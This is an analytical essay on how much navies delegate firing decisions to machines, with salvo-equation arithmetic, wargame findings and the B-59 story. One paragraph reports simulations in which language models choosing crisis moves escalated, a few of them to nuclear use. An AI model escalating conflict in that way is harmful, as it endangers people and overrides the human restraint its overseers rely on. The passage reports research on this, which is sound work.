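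The PLA's habit of centralised command makes it harder to predict how much it would delegate to machines. A Chinese warship has a political commissar alongside the captain, and a Communist Party committee aboard makes major decisions collectively, although the captain can act alone in an emergency. PLA newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who distrust their captains might be equally unwilling to trust a machine, or they might prefer software because it would apply headquarters' rules exactly. Chinese strategists also put great weight on controlling how a conflict escalates, which is a reason to have humans decide when to fire first. None of this is direct evidence of what a Chinese ship would do in a mass missile attack.

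### Russia and Iran

Russian warships have carried automatic close-range guns since Soviet times, but having them aboard doesn't guarantee a fast response. The cruiser *Moskva* had six when, by Ukrainian and US accounts, two Ukrainian missiles sank her in 2022. Russia's uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, which has a nuclear engine and warhead, is meant to cross an ocean, so it must navigate for long periods without contact. But navigating alone doesn't require choosing a target, and its builders may intend it only for targets that people have already chosen.

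Russian sources have long claimed that P-700 Granit anti-ship missiles cooperate in flight. In their account, one missile flies high to find the ships and assigns them as targets to the others. No public combat record confirms this. At the UN, Russia accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

Iran delegates a great deal, mainly to people. Its Revolutionary Guards reorganised into provincial commands in 2008 so that local units could keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. The crews of their small boats make their own decisions. Among machines, Iran delegates most to simple ones, such as mines and one-way attack drones. An Iranian mine nearly sank the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988, and the drones typically fly to preset coordinates.

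| Country | Documented | Inferred | Asserted without public proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Close-range guns, mines, uncrewed vessels on display | Crews can leave the guns to fire automatically | The navy will remove people from most firing decisions |
| Russia | Close-range guns, opposition to a binding treaty | Poseidon navigates for long periods without contact | Granit missiles divide targets among themselves |
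| Iran | Mines, preset drones, local commanders with wide authority | Units that lose contact keep attacking | AI gives its anti-ship missiles better judgement |

The claim that adversaries involve humans less is therefore unproven for most naval engagements. All three countries automate close-range defence or use mines, as does the United States. A peacetime record is also a weak guide to war, because a crew can change a gun's mode in seconds. A US commander would be unwise to assume that a Chinese ship will fire only with human approval, though there is no good public evidence that it would fire without it.

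### The case for machine speed

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, builds on the argument that human approval limits the speed of the whole OODA loop. It says an opponent who removes the person could complete many cycles while the other side completes one. The article accepts that people add value to most military decisions and limits its argument to cases where the difference in speed decides the outcome.

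A mass missile attack is the best naval example of why speed matters, because the defender's approvals have to wait for one officer. Speed also helps the attacker, because software could assign missiles to targets and time the launches so that they all arrive at once. In *The Surface Navy in an AI World*, Wirtz argues that well-designed AI can identify thousands of targets and allocate weapons among them faster than an opponent can respond.

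The article's evidence that rivals are pulling ahead comes mostly from cyber conflict. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. Such attacks don't use up missiles or require a ship to come within range. The article opens by asserting that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but later claims only that they "may not accept" the same limit.

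In *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2021), retired US Navy captains Galdorisi and Tangredi similarly assert that China and Russia are investing hundreds of billions in AI, much of it for military advantage. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure delegation, because the same money could buy decision aids. Galdorisi and Tangredi want AI to help sailors make better decisions faster, which would keep a person in the loop.

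Wirtz also reports that US forces struck more than 5,500 targets in the first 11 days of the war with Iran, including over 60 ships at sea. That is roughly one target every three minutes, even though US policy requires human judgement over the use of force. His figures don't show how people approved each strike, and fixed targets on land are easier to plan for than moving ships. Still, the figures suggest that a force can reach a very high tempo without removing people from targeting altogether, because many people can work on different targets at once.

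### Hughes's salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed a simple model of a missile exchange between fleets. It treats the exchange as one large salvo and counts the missiles that get through:

ships lost = (αA − yB)/w

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of attacking ships | 4 |
| α | Missiles from each attacker that would hit if nothing stopped them | 4 |
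| B | Number of defending ships | 3 |
| y | Missiles that each defending ship stops | 5 |
| w | Hits needed to disable one defending ship | 2 |

The four attackers fire 16 missiles and the three defenders stop 15. The missile that gets through counts as a loss of half a ship, because it takes two hits to disable one. In practice, the ship is damaged but may still be able to fight.

Now suppose that slow decisions leave each defender time to stop only three missiles. The defenders stop nine and seven get through, enough to disable three and a half ships. The fleet has only three, so it loses all of them. (The formula needs these limits added by hand, because a fleet can't lose more ships than it has or fewer than none.)

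| Missiles each defender stops | Missiles that get through | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |

Small changes have large effects here because the attack and the defence are nearly equal. Each missile that a defender fails to stop adds to the small number that get through, so if each ship intercepts one fewer missile, the fleet loses up to one and a half more ships. A fleet with a large surplus of defences could miss the same number of interceptions and suffer no damage.

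The fall from five interceptions to three is an assumption. The earlier examples of shots lost to delay show why a slow crew might stop fewer missiles, but they involve repeated attempts at a single missile, while y is the number of missiles a ship stops under mass attack. Late detection or an empty magazine would also reduce y. The number of ships matters as much as speed. If the attackers brought a fifth ship and the defenders still stopped five missiles each, the defenders would lose two and a half ships instead of half a ship.

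### The value of firing first

Hughes's main advice to naval commanders was to attack effectively first. Chinese doctrine also emphasises the advantage of striking first, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The equation shows why. In an example with two equal fleets of three ships, each ship fires four missiles and two hits disable a ship.

| Missiles each ship stops | Losses on each side if both fire together | Losses if one side fires first |
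|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | First side 0, other side 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | First side 0, other side 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | Neither side loses a ship |

With weak defences, both fleets are destroyed if they fire together, but if one fires first, it survives undamaged. In the middle row, the fleet that fires second has only one and a half ships left, counting a damaged ship as half. It can therefore fire only six missiles, fewer than the nine its opponent can stop. When each ship can stop four missiles, firing first gains nothing.

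The last column assumes that the first salvo arrives before the other side launches. A missile flying at 290 m/s takes about 17 minutes to cover 300 km. If the second fleet has already found its attacker, it can launch in that time, making the exchange simultaneous again. A lead of a few seconds therefore matters little at long range, although it could be decisive between boats a few kilometres apart.

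### Search, transit and missile stocks

A fleet has to find the enemy before it can fire first, and the search may take far longer than approving the shot.

| Step in a long-range attack | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding and identifying the enemy ships | 4 hours |
| Moving into range | 3 hours |
| Human approval | 10 minutes |
| Missile flight over 300 km | 17 minutes |

Removing the approval would shorten the attack by about 2%. A better search aircraft that halved the time taken by the first step would save twelve times as much.

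The effect on who fires first is similarly small in the open ocean. Suppose each side has a constant chance per minute of finding the other and fires as soon as it has found the enemy and approved the shot. The chance that the slower decision-maker still fires first is

P = T₂/(T₁ + T₂) × e^(−d/T₂)

Here T₁ is the slower side's average search time, T₂ is its opponent's, and d is the extra time the slower side takes to decide.

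| Average search times | Extra decision time | Chance that the slower side fires first |
|---|---|---|
| Both 4 hours | 10 minutes | 48% |
| Slower side 2 hours, opponent 4 hours | 10 minutes | 64% |
| Both 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 30% |
| Both 20 minutes | 30 seconds | 49% |

A fleet that waits ten minutes for human approval but searches twice as well as its opponent fires first nearly two-thirds of the time. The same delay is a serious handicap in a narrow strait, where both sides find each other quickly. Cutting the approval time to 30 seconds removes almost all of that handicap while keeping a human in the loop.

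These calculations leave out one good argument for speed: the target moves while the officer is deciding. A ship at 30 knots can travel 16 km during a 17-minute missile flight. If approval takes ten minutes, the ship can travel 25 km before the missile arrives, and the area it might be in becomes two and a half times as large. The missile may then miss the ship unless its sensor can search that area or someone sends it an update. A 30-second approval would increase the area by only about 6%. In this example, approval needs to be fast compared with the missile's flight, but it doesn't have to be instant.

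Transit takes even longer, and software that decides in a second does not shorten it. Crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific at 20 knots takes more than ten days. The Rampage, a 14-foot autonomous boat pictured in Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*, has a range of 150 nautical miles and a top speed of 15 knots, so another vessel would have to carry it most of the way.

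A fleet can also run out of missiles. Defense Daily cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, warns that replacing the most advanced weapons can take years. If a destroyer carried 60 interceptors and fired two at each incoming missile, it could engage 30 missiles. It would run out of interceptors in two and a half minutes if it engaged a missile every five seconds, or in five minutes if each decision took ten seconds. Faster decisions might save the ship during those minutes, but it would then have to leave the battle to reload.

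### Firing first at the wrong target

In Hughes's equation, α counts only missiles aimed at a real enemy ship. If one of the four attackers in the example fires at a decoy, 12 missiles reach the fleet instead of 16. The defenders can stop 15, so they lose nothing. The attackers have also revealed their approximate position, and the ship that fired at the decoy may have no missiles left. An opponent who knows that a fleet fires automatically at certain signals has a strong reason to imitate those signals.

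Whether a check is worth the time depends on how often it finds a mistake. In the open-ocean example, a ten-minute check lowers the chance of firing first from 50% to 48%. If firing at the wrong target is as bad as letting the enemy fire first, the check is worthwhile when it prevents a wrong shot in more than 2 cases out of 100. In the narrow strait, it would have to prevent about 20 in 100. These thresholds fall sharply if the wrong target might be an airliner or a neutral warship, because the loss would be more than wasted missiles.

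### The Hudson Institute's wargames

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that crewed and uncrewed vessels weaken each other when they fight together. "Manned-unmanned teaming concepts suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components," he told Fabey (2026), in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*. His objection to mixed formations doesn't apply to software that advises an officer aboard a ship.

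One of Clark's examples is stealth. A submarine or stealth fighter can stay hidden with an uncrewed partner only if the partner is equally hard to detect. A partner that is stealthy and can travel far enough to avoid drawing attention would be expensive and complex, so the Navy could afford few and would hesitate to lose any. That removes much of the reason for using an uncrewed vessel. Clark accepts that a medium uncrewed surface vessel could carry extra missiles for a carrier group, where stealth matters less.

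The argument draws on wargames that Hudson ran from 2024 to 2026. Clark told Janes that Hudson conducted them with the US Navy. Janes' *Wargames underscore value of hedge or tailored forces touted by CNO* describes one scenario in which players faced a Chinese blockade of Taiwan between 2035 and 2040 while Russia used the opportunity to threaten NATO, and another involving Iranian forces around the Red Sea. The players included serving US and allied military personnel, government officials and industry experts.

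The resulting report, *Righting the Ship* by Clark, Byrd and Patt, came out on 3 November 2026. According to Janes, the games were meant to develop "hedge forces", units tailored to one difficult problem, so they began from the idea that such forces were worth having. Clark had already argued in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that hedge forces should consist mainly of uncrewed systems. Experienced players can expose flaws in a plan, and the Navy's involvement gave Hudson access to people who would have to carry it out. But to show that teaming itself was the problem, the organisers would have had to play the same battle with teamed and separate forces and compare the results. Janes reports no such comparison.

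A related game took place on 30 July. The invitation, Hudson Institute's *Counter-C5ISR Tailored Forces Wargame* (2026), describes a half-day session for a Navy research centre on attacking an enemy's sensors and communications in the Western Pacific. It presents tailored forces as a complement to carriers and other general-purpose ships, so fighting separately would still leave the Navy with a large crewed fleet.

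Separating uncrewed forces from crewed ones could push the Navy to delegate more to machines. An uncrewed group far from any crewed ship needs either a long communications link, which an enemy can jam, or permission to act without one. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Clark writes that hedge forces based near an opponent could respond "quickly, potentially automatically" to aggression. People at a headquarters ashore could still approve the shots while the link held.

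*Righting the Ship* is so recent that the best counterarguments come from earlier work. Horowitz wants the Navy to buy medium autonomous warships as partners for crewed ships, much as the Air Force plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside its fighters. He argues that a mixed fleet would be harder to cripple and would give China more targets to worry about. Wirtz proposes a new frigate designed from the start to operate with large uncrewed vessels. Either design could answer Clark if his real complaint is that the Navy has added uncrewed vessels to formations built for crewed ships, but neither solves the problem of a noisy drone beside a quiet submarine.

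A wargame on undersea drones supports the advocates of integration. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* reports on a two-day game in November 2025 about a conflict over Taiwan. The drones showed promise in pre-war surveillance, mine countermeasures and swarming attacks at chokepoints, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The organisers judged them useful, though not decisive, and only if they were deployed in large numbers, planned for in advance and used as part of wider military operations. This finding does not go as far as saying that every drone needs a crewed partner nearby.

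Senior officials disagree about how quickly the Navy should adopt uncrewed systems. Admiral Caudle supports tailored forces but told an audience that plans for deploying uncrewed systems were still too fragile for a full hybrid fleet, according to Defense Daily. A leader of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants the Navy to move much faster and cancel crewed programmes (Seck, 2026, *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says*). Neither man was responding to the Hudson report.

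### When speed leads to escalation

Winning a missile exchange is a poor result if neither government wanted it. Suppose two rival navies send armed USVs into the same strait. A Blue boat automatically points its fire-control radar at any vessel within 5 km. A Red boat automatically fires if such a radar locks on to it. Each rule is defensible by itself, since Blue wants to be ready and Red wants to survive. If a fault lets the Red boat drift to within 4.9 km of the Blue boat, Blue's radar locks on, Red fires and other Blue boats fire back. The two countries may be exchanging missiles before anyone at either headquarters has read the first alert. Writers on the subject call this a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused in financial markets.

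RAND, a US research organisation, tested similar fears in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. A government that publicly lets its weapons fire automatically makes its threat more credible, because an opponent can't hope that a nervous officer will hesitate. But it also loses the chance to hold fire when the opponent has made a mistake.

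The RAND researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially that the other side wants to back down. They called the work exploratory. One wargame can show that a path to escalation is plausible, but not how often a real crisis would follow it. The players were also imagining how autonomous weapons would behave, and might have set the weapons more cautiously in a real crisis.

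Tom Shugart of CNAS, a retired submarine commander, later organised a game closer to the example of the two boats. According to Breaking Defense, the game simulated a crisis in the South China Sea in which the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both the United States and China deployed large uncrewed forces. Some existing rules of the road require precautions that an uncrewed boat cannot take, such as posting lookouts. The experts in the game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels even if China refused.

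Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" through restraint, because it would probably program its vessels to behave safely anyway. Rules such as keeping a minimum distance reduce the risk of an accident without adding a human decision to missile defence. They protect less well against a deliberate attack, and an opponent who knows them could use them to crowd the vessels out of an area.

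Newer experiments let language models make the crisis decisions. Stanford HAI describes a simulation in which all five models tested escalated in some form, and in a few cases used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts responded broadly alike but differed in which actions they chose.

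These results don't transfer easily to ships. The models are now old, and they chose national strategy from written descriptions, while Aegis applies fixed rules to radar tracks. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and argue that researchers don't yet know why the models escalate. The cause might be the models' training, the instructions or the design of the game, and each would need a different remedy. The experiments are most relevant to a fleet headquarters that asks a language model for courses of action and then has little time to question the answer.

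CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that writers have focused on the risks of AI in war and neglected its possible advantages in bargaining. Better information might, for example, help a government recognise a bluff or see that an opponent's ships were withdrawing. But that advantage comes from software that helps people understand a crisis, and a navy can use such software without letting it fire weapons.

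### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of human restraint at sea comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, US warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled that the submarine had lost contact with Moscow and that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, refused his consent and prevented a nuclear war.

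The evidence for that version is disputed. Orlov's account became widely known only about forty years later, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Even Orlov recalled Savitsky calming down, consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, and then deciding to surface, rather than a formal vote that Arkhipov alone blocked. Arkhipov recalled that the most dangerous moment came later, after the submarine had surfaced and US aircraft were flying low over it and firing. The accounts differ on whether the captain had authority to use the torpedo without an order from Moscow.

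If Orlov was right, people both created the danger and ended it. An automatic rule to fire when explosions came close would have been disastrous, but a lock that needed a code from Moscow would have prevented a launch whatever the officers felt. Savitsky had a colleague to consult and enough time to change his mind, while an officer facing a sea-skimming missile may have neither. The B-59 incident better supports requiring a second person's consent before a ship starts a war than requiring one person to approve every shot in its defence.
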